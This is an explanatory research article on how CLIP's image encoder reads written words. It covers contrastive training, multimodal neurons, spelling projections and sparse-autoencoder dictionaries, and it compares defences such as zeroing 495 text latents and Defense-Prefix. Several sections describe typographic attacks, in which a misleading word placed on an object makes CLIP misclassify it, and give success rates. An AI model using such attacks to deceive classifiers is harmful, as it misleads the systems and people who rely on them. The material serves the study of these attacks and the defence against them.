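# Written words and depicted objects in sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP

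## How CLIP reads text in images, and what a sparse autoencoder adds

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of writing into a vector of the same length. Training brings the two vectors close together when the writing belongs with the picture. The image encoder learned to recognise objects and read words in pictures this way. For example, CLIP can label an apple an iPod if a sheet of paper with "iPod" written on it is stuck to the apple.

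Researchers have since studied whether the encoder reads words and recognizes objects in different places. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds the encoder's internal activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. This set is called the dictionary, and each of its units is called a latent. For dogs, the dictionary has separated the word from the object if some latents respond to the written word "dog" and others to pictures of dogs, but not if a single latent responds to both.

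### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions, gathered from the internet. Training runs in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ set at 32,768. The encoders produce a vector for every image and every caption in the batch, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. A batch allows about 1.07 billion pairings, of which 32,768 are real. The loss covers the whole grid:

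$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term treats each image as a multiple-choice question with all the captions as options, and the second does the same for each caption, with the images as options. The loss falls when matching pairs score higher and mismatched pairs score lower. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the probabilities.

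CLIP can classify images without being retrained. To sort photographs into cats and dogs, a user writes "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", runs both phrases through the text encoder, and picks the phrase whose vector has the higher cosine similarity with the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples from the dataset being classified. Radford and colleagues' best model correctly classified 76.2% of images this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories.

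Small shifts in cosine have a large effect on CLIP's output. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100. At that value, an image with a cosine of 0.27 to "a photo of an apple" and 0.25 to "a photo of an iPod" (invented figures) gets probabilities of 88% for apple and 12% for iPod. A word in the picture can reverse the answer by moving the two cosines only a few hundredths.

### Why captions teach an image encoder to read

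CLIP's training loss falls whenever the image encoder picks up anything in the pixels that helps pick out the right caption, whether or not it is an object. When the caption repeats a word printed in the image, that word is very useful. For example, an encoder that can read can easily match a book cover to a caption that gives the book's title.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat text shown in the image in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. Text-recognition software found text in 54.6% of the images. Of the words in the captions, 15.4% also appeared in the image when matched exactly, and 30.5% when the matching allowed for recognition errors.

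Lin and colleagues then painted over the text and scored the images again with OpenAI's CLIP. The average similarity between text-bearing images and their captions fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over similar regions that didn't line up with the text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. They also trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B in which the captions heavily overlapped with the text in the images. Those models became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks.

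OpenAI trained CLIP on a different set of 400 million pairs, where the overlap between captions and text in the images may well be lower than in LAION-2B. LAION-2B's makers used OpenAI's model to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and this filter favors images whose text matches the caption. The training experiment does not depend on the overlap figure, and it is the better evidence that captions are the cause.

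CLIP reads some kinds of text better than others. Radford and colleagues report 90.0% zero-shot accuracy on cropped photographs of single words, but 51.0% on house numbers from street photographs. On handwritten digits CLIP scored 88.4%, which is worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. It reads clearly printed words best, which matters for experiments that use handwriting.

CLIP can receive two kinds of text. Rendered text is part of the image's pixels and enters through the image encoder. Caption text, which includes prompts such as "a photo of a dog", enters through the text encoder as a sequence of word pieces. An SAE attached to the image encoder receives no caption text, so when one of its latents responds to the word "dog", the word was visible in the image.

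Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested the image encoder by itself. They rendered each category name as an image and checked which of these word images the encoder placed nearest to a given photograph. The right name came first for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs in Places 365, which has 365 scene categories. Guessing would give 0.1% and 0.3%. When the text encoder processed the names as captions instead, the scores were 56.7% and 37.3%. The image encoder therefore matches pictures of words to photographs of what they name more often than chance, but much less reliably than CLIP matches captions to the same photographs.

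CLIP can also read meaningless strings of letters. Materzyńska and colleagues rendered 20,000 random letter strings as images and had CLIP match each image to the same set of strings written as text. CLIP ranked the correct string first 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. This gives us reason to expect latents for letters alone, in addition to the latents joining a word to its object that the playground result led us to expect.

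### Inside the vision transformer

The dictionary experiments use versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. A common one, ViT-B/32, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide. Each square becomes a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token. The model adds one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. All 50 tokens pass through 12 layers, then a linear map turns the class token into the image embedding that CLIP compares with captions.

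Every layer has two steps. In the attention step, tokens take in information from one another. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned weights. For the class token, a head works out how much weight to give every token in the image, and then adds up vectors computed from those tokens in that proportion. In the second step a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Neither step overwrites a token. Both add to it, as in the equation that Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, give for the state $l_i$ after layer $i$:

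$$l_i = l_{i-1} + \mathrm{MHSA}(l_{i-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(l_{i-1} + \mathrm{MHSA}(l_{i-1})\big)$$

MHSA (multi-head self-attention) stands for the combined output of the heads. The running total is called the residual stream. Because the heads' contributions are added together, an experimenter can remove one without changing the other terms in that layer's attention output.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so a written word can change CLIP's answer only if attention heads carry information about its letters from the patches that contain the word to the class token. An SAE can be attached at any point along that route, to the patch tokens or the class token, after an early or late layer.

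### What the sparse autoencoder does

The individual numbers in a 768-number activation vector tend to be hard to interpret, since each one may respond to several unrelated things. The idea behind an SAE is that the meaningful units are directions in the space, that there are far more of them than 768, and that any one input uses only a few. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,n_j + b$$

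Here $f_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$, $n_j$ is that latent's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the biases $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$, and the directions are all learned. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so each activation is either positive or zero.

The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the length of $x$. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used a factor of 64 on ViT-B/32, which gives 64 × 768 = 49,152 latents. (CLIP's text encoder also has a vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces, but this is a coincidence.) With a larger factor, one broad latent can split into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

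With so many latents, good reconstruction is easy, and the difficulty lies in getting it with few of them active. One method adds a penalty on the total activation, the L1 norm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m} |f_j(x)|$$

A higher $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The number of active latents still varies from input to input, and the penalty slightly reduces every activation, including those needed for the reconstruction. Top-K selection drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the limit directly. Joseph and colleagues trained both kinds, with $k$ at 64, 128 or 256 for Top-K. They found 300 to 700 active latents per patch token, compared with 20 to 50 in comparable dictionaries for the language model GPT-2.

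The choice between Top-K and L1 affects how to interpret an experiment on words and objects. Top-K keeps only the k largest activations. Writing "dog" across a photograph of a cat activates new latents, which can push a cat latent near the cut-off to zero even though its own input has hardly changed. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty computes each activation separately, so a latent drops to zero only when its own input falls.

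Neither the L1 nor the Top-K version has a term that separates words from objects, and sparsity can favor merging them. Suppose CLIP represents a dog and the written word "dog" as perpendicular directions, both of length 1, and an image of a dog food bag with a dog on the front contains both. Two separate latents reconstruct that activation with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and under Top-K it uses one active latent instead of two. If the SAE's training images mostly show the word and the animal together, training favors the combined latent, which may then also fire, more weakly, on either one alone. So a latent that responds to both could result from the SAE's training images even though CLIP represents the two separately.

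### Typographic attacks and the three test sets

A typographic attack places a misleading word in an image so that the model names the word instead of the object. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of single neurons in CLIP. They credit Alec Radford with first noticing that CLIP was learning to read and with proposing the attacks.

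The attack needs no access to the model and no computation. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, where a pink note with the word "dog" on it makes CLIP classify a cat as a dog. They also found that larger CLIP models are more susceptible than smaller ones.

Experimenters can add the words with software or photograph real ones. Azuma and Matsui (2023) did both in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. With software, they printed a wrong category name at a random place on each picture in ten ordinary image datasets, in one of three fonts and one of eight colours. The average accuracy of ViT-B/32 across the datasets fell from 61.6% to 34.6%. There are three standard test sets of photographed attacks, and the table gives the accuracy that Azuma and Matsui measured on each with the same model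 and no defence.

| Test set | Images | Content | Accuracy on the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | Objects with coloured tags, 100 categories | 47.2% |
| Disentangling | 171 | Everyday objects with sticky notes | 43.3% |
| PAINT | 110 | Everyday objects with notes | 50.0% |

Azuma and Matsui made the RTA-100 dataset themselves. They wrote the name of one object in the set on a tag, put the tag on a different object (a frisbee labelled "pen", for instance) and photographed it with a phone from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes RTA-100 as a mixture of synthetic and real images, and seems to conflate it with the other datasets in Azuma and Matsui's paper.

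The Disentangling set comes from Materzyńska and colleagues, who describe 180 images of 20 objects with 8 attack words. *Dyslexify* (2025) also gives 180 images, but Azuma and Matsui count 171 in 19 categories. Both counts give nine images per object, so one object may have been dropped. Ilharco and colleagues made the PAINT set to test their method of the same name, which mixes the weights of a model before and after extra training.

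For all three, Azuma and Matsui give the model the names of the objects and the words on the tags as candidate answers, and count an answer as correct if it names the object. A wrong answer can be something other than the word on the tag, so low accuracy alone overstates how often the attack worked as intended. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often the model picks the written word.

Baselines also differ between papers. Joseph and colleagues report 66% on RTA-100, 54% on Disentangling and 63% on PAINT for an undefended ViT-B/32, all well above the figures in the table. Different pretrained weights or prompts could explain the gap, so a defence is best judged against the baseline in its own paper. The sets are also small, and a single photograph in PAINT changes the score by 0.9 percentage points. A newer set, *SCAM* (2025), has 1,162 images of 660 objects with 206 attack words,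 photographed by nine people in varied surroundings.

### Five images that would show a split

The attack sets measure CLIP's answers, but they cannot show what a latent responds to, because every picture pairs an object with a wrong word. A latent that fires on a cat with a "dog" note might respond to any writing, to the word "dog", or to dogs in any form. Separating these possibilities takes a controlled comparison of as few as five images: a photograph of a dog, the word "dog" on a blank background, a photograph of a cat with "dog" written on it, the same cat photograph with an unrelated word such as "chair", and the cat photograph with no writing.

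The activations below are invented, to show the pattern that each kind of latent would produce.

| Latent | Dog photo | "dog" on blank ground | Cat photo with "dog" | Cat photo with "chair" | Plain cat photo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object latent for dogs | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Word latent, any lettering | 0.0 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Word latent for "dog" | 0.0 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
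| Fused latent for dogs | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

An object latent fires on the depicted thing but not on its written name. A word latent does the reverse, and it may respond to all lettering or only to particular words. A fused latent fires on both the thing and its name.

The dog photograph and the bare word are the most important images, since only a fused latent responds strongly to both. The cat picture with "chair" written on it separates a latent for lettering in general from one for "dog". If the writing is on a note, this picture also controls for the note itself, which covers part of the cat and adds a pale rectangle to the scene. The plain cat photograph helps identify latents for something broader, such as pets or fur. A latent for pets would fire on the dog and on all three cat pictures, and without the plain cat, its response could be mistaken for a response to the writing.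 The cat with "dog" written on it is the attack itself, and it shows whether a response to the bare word still occurs when the word is in a cluttered scene.

In practice, each column would need many images, with different dogs and cats and the words in several fonts, sizes and positions. The experimenter also has to choose which tokens to measure. A word latent might fire only on the patches that contain the letters, and measuring the class token alone would miss it.

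Many studies label a latent more quickly, by looking at the few images in a large collection that activate it most. This cannot replace the comparison. Suppose the collection has 5,000 photographs of dogs and ten pictures of the bare word. The fused latent in the table activates at about 7.6 on the photographs and 5.2 on the word, so its top twenty images will all be photographs of dogs, just like the object latent's. Images that show the word and the animal together, such as bags of dog food, are also ambiguous, because they could be the top images for an object latent, a word latent or a fused one.

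Liu and colleagues show a latent for which the images that activate it most strongly look unlike each other but contain similar words, including "Tamron" and "Tabor". This makes it unlikely that the latent represents an object, but it could respond to lettering in general or to something narrower, such as words beginning with "Ta". Testing the same scenes with other words in place of "Tamron" would show which.

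The five images can't show whether a latent that passes as a word latent for "dog" tracks the word's spelling or its meaning. Finding out would take further words, such as "dig", which is spelled similarly, and "puppy", which is close in meaning. A latent can also fire without affecting CLIP's answer. Ablation tests for this by setting the latent to zero while the encoder processes the cat with the "dog" note, then checking whether CLIP goes back to classifying the image as a cat.

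## What single neurons and linear projections showed first

Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, two studies looked for words and objects inside it and found contrasting results. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons that fire both for a thing and for its written name. A year later, Materzyńska and colleagues found a linear map that removes nearly all of CLIP's ability to read while keeping most of its ability to recognise objects, and another that does the reverse.

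### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues mainly studied RN50x4, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet rather than a vision transformer. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image and has no class token or patch tokens. Each neuron in their study is the output of one of the roughly 2,560 filters in the last convolutional layer.

For each neuron, they collected the dataset images that activated it most and used an optimiser to generate an image that activates it strongly, a method known as feature visualization. They also rendered English words as images and noted which ones made the neuron fire. Of these tests, the last is the most similar to the bare word in the five-image comparison.

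Neuron 244 in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". In contrast, a face neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. Units like neuron 244 are called multimodal neurons, after cells in the human brain that neuroscientists described in 2005. One of those cells responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

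In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and 6% had no clear interpretation. These figures do not give the share of multimodal neurons, because a neuron that responds only to pictures can also be interpretable.

The strongest activations can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. The researchers labelled about 650 images across the full activation range of a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, but the neuron also fired more weakly for people close to him, such as Mike Pence.

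Part of this layer's response to letters comes from a handful of spelling neurons. One detects "-ing", and its activation depends roughly on how many letters would have to change to produce that ending. The layer as a whole mixes spelling with meaning. When Goh and colleagues compared the activations for different word images, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". Arithmetic on these vectors, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving "queen", worked in some cases once they masked the spelling neurons.

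### From the finance neuron to typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name should be enough to activate it. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. OpenAI called it the finance neuron when it announced the research in March 2021. Dollar signs drawn over a photograph of a poodle activated this neuron, and CLIP classified the poodle as a piggy bank.

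Other attacks used ordinary words. With "iPod" written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, the model assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat". For an unaltered picture of a chihuahua, the model's top answer was "chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written eight times over the same picture, the probability of "chihuahua" fell to 1.5%, and "pizza" received 83.7%.

To find out how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues added text to 1,000 ImageNet images at the same eight positions. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class. Without added text, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the images.

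| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates came from a linear probe, a single layer trained on ImageNet's labels on top of the image encoder. The probe did not use CLIP's text encoder, so the added text must have moved the image encoder's own activations towards those for the target class. A match between the added word and the class name cannot explain the whole effect, since "meow" shares no word with "Siamese cat". The probe could have learned to use "trash" directly, because some ImageNet photographs of bins probably have the word written on them, but it is much less likely to have learned "meow" that way from photographs of cats.

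The attacks provide less evidence about any one neuron. Dollar signs change many activations at once, so the piggy-bank result alone does not show how much of the error passes through neuron 1330. Ablating the neuron during the attack would show this.

### Projections that separate reading from seeing

Materzyńska and colleagues studied directions instead of neurons, using a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 vision transformer. The model's image and text encoders both produce vectors of 512 numbers. Without changing CLIP, the researchers learned a matrix $W$ with $k$ rows that maps each vector $x$ to a shorter one, $Wx$. They then compared images and text using the shorter vectors.

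Each training example had five parts: an ImageNet photograph, its class name as text, a string rendered on a white background, the same string as text, and the photograph with the string written on it. Three pairs of these match in what is written:

- the rendered string and the text string
- the photograph with writing and the rendered string
- the photograph with writing and the text string

Three others match in what is depicted:

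- the photograph and its class name
- the photograph with writing and that class name
- the photograph with and without the writing

The "learn to spell" matrix minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spell}} = \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{written}} L_p \;-\; \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{depicted}} L_p \;+\; \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert$$

where $L_p$ is CLIP's own contrastive loss on one kind of pair. The "forget to spell" matrix has the signs of the two sums reversed. The last term, with $\gamma$ at 0.5, pushes the rows of $W$ to be perpendicular and of length 1, so that $W$ discards some directions and leaves the rest unstretched. The final version of each matrix kept all three terms that it was meant to improve and only one of the three that it was meant to worsen.

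The strings came from a list of 202,587 English words, with 20,258 held back for testing. Half of the training examples used random letters instead of words. A matrix trained only on real words could have learned to match their meanings without keeping the spelling. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | CLIP (512 numbers) | Learn to spell (64) | Forget to spell (256) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
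| Classify an ImageNet photograph | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Classify it with a random word or string on it | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Match a rendered word to its text | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Match a rendered nonsense string to its text | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |
| Match a word written on a photograph to its text | 62.6 | 90.3 | 0.2 |

The spelling matrix's 64-dimensional output is better than the full embedding for recognising written words, but almost useless for recognising objects. Reading accuracy was highest at 64 dimensions and fell with more or fewer. The other matrix lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 6 points but raises it by 8 on photographs with writing. This narrows the gap between the two tasks from 24 points in unmodified CLIP to 10, and some of the remaining gap may come from letters that cover the object.

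The forgetting matrix still matches 1.4% of real words but only 0.1% of nonsense strings, so a trace of the words' meaning may survive among the directions for objects. Any such trace is not essential to recognition. When Materzyńska and colleagues penalised a further kind of written pair, the match rate for real words fell to 0.1% and ImageNet accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point. Accuracy depended far more on the constraint on the rows of $W$. Without it, the forgetting matrix classified only 12.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

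Training used only computer-rendered text, but the forgetting matrix also worked on photographs of real notes. On the Disentangling set, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. The researchers used both matrices to steer an image generator. The spelling matrix produced legible but imperfect letters. The forgetting matrix produced pictures of the thing with hardly any detectable words, though the pictures sometimes had a texture that resembled writing.

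Azuma and Matsui later tested the published projection on more datasets and found a larger loss of accuracy. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 49.5%. On photographed attacks it rose from 46.8% to 63.6%, but on software-made attacks it rose only from 34.6% to 37.4%. The loss was 8 points on ImageNet, which had supplied the training photographs, 12 on pet breeds and 18 on car models. Some of the loss on cars may come from a reduced ability to read their badges, but this cannot explain the loss on pets. The projection evidently removes information about objects as well as spelling.

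### How mixed neurons can leave separable directions

A small example shows how both findings can hold. Let $s$ be the strength of a depicted dog in an image and $r$ the strength of the written word "dog", and suppose that two neurons respond as follows:

$$a = s + 0.5\,r, \qquad b = 0.5\,s + r$$

A photograph of a dog, with $s=1$ and $r=0$, gives activations of 1 and 0.5. The bare word gives 0.5 and 1. Both neurons fire on both images, so anyone who studied them singly would call them multimodal. But two weighted sums recover the original signals exactly:

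$$s = \frac{4a-2b}{3}, \qquad r = \frac{4b-2a}{3}$$

Each sum is a direction in activation space that a linear projection can pick out. Linear projections would fail to separate the photograph from the word only if both produced the same pattern across all the neurons, differing at most in strength.

The example also suggests why forgetting to spell lowers accuracy. The photograph's vector is (1, 0.5) and the word's is (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Removing the word's direction shortens the photograph's vector to 60% of its length, and a weaker signal is harder to detect among the other things in the image. If the two directions were perpendicular, removing one would not weaken the other.

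In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) went further and concluded that CLIP's image encoder has no shared representation for the meanings of written words and pictures. They printed 150 category words over each of 274 pictures. When the printed words were among the possible answers, they changed 74% of CLIP's answers for specific categories and 93% for broad ones. People are slower to name a picture when the word on it is related in meaning, but the words that changed CLIP's answer were no closer in meaning to the picture than the words that did not. The result was the same for RN50x4, the model with the Spider-Man neuron.

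Their other main test compared the image vectors with one another. Printing "animal" on every picture made all the vectors more alike but had no special effect on the pictures of animals, and printing "person" had a similar effect. Lemesle and colleagues take this as evidence that words and pictures have different representations. But it is weak evidence against fused units, because a printed word could add roughly the same vector to every picture. The differences between the pictures would then stay about the same, even if the added vector pointed towards animals. The results fit an encoder that keeps words and objects partly separate, but they do not rule out neurons that respond to both.

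### Polysemantic neurons in the vision transformer

The Spider-Man neuron belongs to a ResNet, and most dictionaries for CLIP use vision transformers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied neurons in the MLP layers of those models. Their direct contribution to the image embedding is close to constant, and ablating them reveals little because other neurons make up for the loss. The researchers therefore followed each neuron's contribution through the later attention heads, which they call its second-order effect. For a neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and an image $I$, it is

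$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\,\sum_{h}\,\sum_{i} p_i(I)\;a_i^{l',h}(I)\;P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w_n$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention from the class token to that token in head $h$ of layer $l'$. The neuron adds to the residual stream along the direction $w_n$. The head's matrix $W_{VO}$ and CLIP's final linear map $P$ then carry that direction into the embedding.

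In ViT-B/32, these effects matter most for neurons in layers 8 to 10 of 12. Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the effect lies roughly along one direction in the embedding space. Gandelsman and colleagues rebuilt each direction as a sum of a few text vectors from CLIP's text encoder, which gave them a list of words for every neuron. One neuron had both "yacht" and "cabriolet" on its list, and the images it affected most showed boats as well as cars.

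To fool CLIP using these overlaps, they had a text-to-image generator draw one animal or vehicle together with unrelated things that share neurons with a different animal or vehicle. On average, CLIP mistook 22.7 of 100 generated dog pictures for deer, compared with 0.3 when the unrelated things came from randomly chosen neurons. For four other pairs of classes, 5 to 8 pictures in 100 fooled it.

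This shows that neurons in the vision transformer mix different objects, but not whether they also mix objects with words. The word lists describe what a neuron adds to the embedding, not what activates it, so a neuron listed under "yacht" might respond to boats, to the written word, or to both.

### What to expect of a dictionary

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. An SAE is meant to separate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this on the class token of a larger CLIP vision transformer, ViT-L/14, by scoring the similarity of the images that activate each unit. The best of the token's original coordinates scored 0.01. In SAEs with no more latents than the token has coordinates, the best latents scored between 0.57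 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. But the test images came from ImageNet, which has few pictures of bare words, so a latent that fires on both an object and its written name could still score well.

The directions for written words and depicted objects in CLIP's embedding are at least partly separable, so a sparse autoencoder could learn word latents and object latents even where single neurons respond to both. The 64-dimensional projection matches nonsense strings almost as well as real words, which strengthens the case for latents that respond to letters alone.

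However, an SAE is trained with less information than the projections were. Materzyńska and colleagues paired photographs with random strings and specified during training which pairs should match. An SAE gets unlabelled images and may merge a word with an object that usually appears beside it. Fused latents are therefore most likely for things that tend to have their names printed on them, such as packaged foods and branded goods, and less likely for a meerkat, whose name rarely appears beside it in a photograph.

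## Switching off 495 text-related latents in a CLIP dictionary

To look for word latents in a dictionary of 49,152 latents, Joseph and colleagues found those that became more active when words appeared on a picture, set them to zero, and checked whether CLIP went back to naming the object. Zeroing 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on the Disentangling set of sticky-note photographs from 54% to 79%.

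### A dictionary trained on ordinary photographs

Joseph and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of ViT-B/32, but used only the last layer's autoencoder to study typographic attacks. Training took one pass through ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs.

The dictionary was trained without attack images, so any text latents it has must come from writing in ImageNet pictures. *Dyslexify* reports watermarks and copyright tags in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training on such pictures should be more likely to produce a latent for lettering in general, or for a common watermark, than one for the written word "meerkat".

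The choice of layer also limits what the experiment can show. CLIP discards the patch tokens after the last layer, so zeroing a latent at the chosen layer can change CLIP's output only through the class token. The experiment can show that a word's influence can be removed from CLIP's nearly finished summary of the image, but it can't show which layers or heads introduced that influence.

Joseph and colleagues do not report whether they used an L1 or a Top-K dictionary for this task, or which pretrained weights their ViT-B/32 used. *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, on Hugging Face, describes a dictionary released by the same group that may indicate what they used. This last-layer autoencoder has 49,152 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. It reconstructs only the class token and accounts for 84% of the variance in the activations. The underlying model comes from OpenCLIP, an open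 reimplementation of CLIP, and was trained on the public DataComp dataset instead of OpenAI's private one.

If the typographic experiment used that model, the different weights would help explain why the experiment's baselines are higher than Azuma and Matsui's. But the released autoencoder was trained on 110 million images, equivalent to about 86 passes through ImageNet, so it may not be the one used in the experiment.

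### How the 495 latents were chosen

To choose the latents, Joseph and colleagues took ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and made a copy of each picture with attack text printed on it. Let $D_{\overline{T}}$ be the original pictures and $D_T$ the copies with text. A latent $j$ enters the set $F$ if its mean activation on the copies exceeds its mean on the originals by more than a threshold $\tau$:

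$$F = \left\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_T}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\overline{T}}}[f_j(x)] + \tau \right\}$$

Every copy with a printed word has its original in the other set, so the depicted objects largely cancel out when the two sets are compared. A latent for dogs should fire about as strongly on a photograph of a dog with "chair" printed on it as on the same photograph without the word. Its two means are then nearly equal, so the rule does not select it.

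The threshold applies to the size of the activation and is not adjusted for how strongly each latent usually fires. At $\tau = 1$, a latent whose activation never exceeds 1 cannot pass, however selective it is for text.

A second step adds latents whose directions are similar to those already in $F$. A latent joins the final set $F^*$ if the cosine between its direction and that of any latent in $F$ is above $\lambda$:

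$$F^* = \left\{\, j \;:\; \max_{m\in F}\; n_j\cdot n_m > \lambda \right\}$$

All directions have length 1, so the dot product is the cosine similarity. Each latent in $F$ has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so it stays in the set. This step is meant to catch text-related latents that the first rule missed.

Joseph and colleagues tested a range of values on validation images and chose $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, which gave the 495 latents. They do not report how many came from each step. In their experiments on other tasks, they searched for $\tau$ only up to 1.0. If they used the same range here, the chosen value is at its upper limit, and a stricter threshold might have worked equally well with fewer latents.

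A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the two directions can be very different. The overlap is still unlikely to be chance, because the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$, and 0.2 is more than five times that.

The second step can therefore let in latents that mostly represent objects. Suppose CLIP has perpendicular directions for dogs and lettering, and a latent's direction has a component of 0.97 along the dog direction and 0.25 along the lettering direction. If a lettering latent is already in $F$, the new latent passes with a cosine of 0.25. Zeroing it would remove much more information about dogs than about text.

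The ablation itself removes the chosen latents from the sum that rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x}' = \sum_{j\notin F^*} f_j(x)\,n_j + b$$

Its effect depends on the image. On a photograph without writing, a pure word latent is already at zero, so the ablation changes nothing.

### Defense-Prefix, the method for comparison

Joseph and colleagues compared the ablation with Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui had published two years earlier. Defense-Prefix changes only the input to the text encoder, by inserting a single learned vector into the prompt just before the class name, as in "a photo of a DP dog".

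Azuma and Matsui trained this vector on ImageNet-100 photographs with the wrong class name printed on them. One loss rewards CLIP for choosing the depicted class. A second loss, with three times the weight, keeps CLIP's predictions on clean photographs close to what they were without the prefix. Removing the second loss lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 60.9% to 55.4%, compared with 61.6% for undefended CLIP.

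The image vector stays the same, including whatever the written word contributed to it, but CLIP compares it with different class vectors. For a photograph of a dog with a "mouse" tag, "a photo of a DP mouse" should be a worse match than "a photo of a mouse". The prefix can work only if the image vector still contains enough information to recognise the dog.

Because Defense-Prefix acts on the text encoder and the ablation acts on the image encoder, it is easy to use both at once.

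### Results on the three attack sets

Joseph and colleagues report the following accuracy on the depicted object, in per cent.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| 495 latents set to zero | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

The ablation lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 percentage points.

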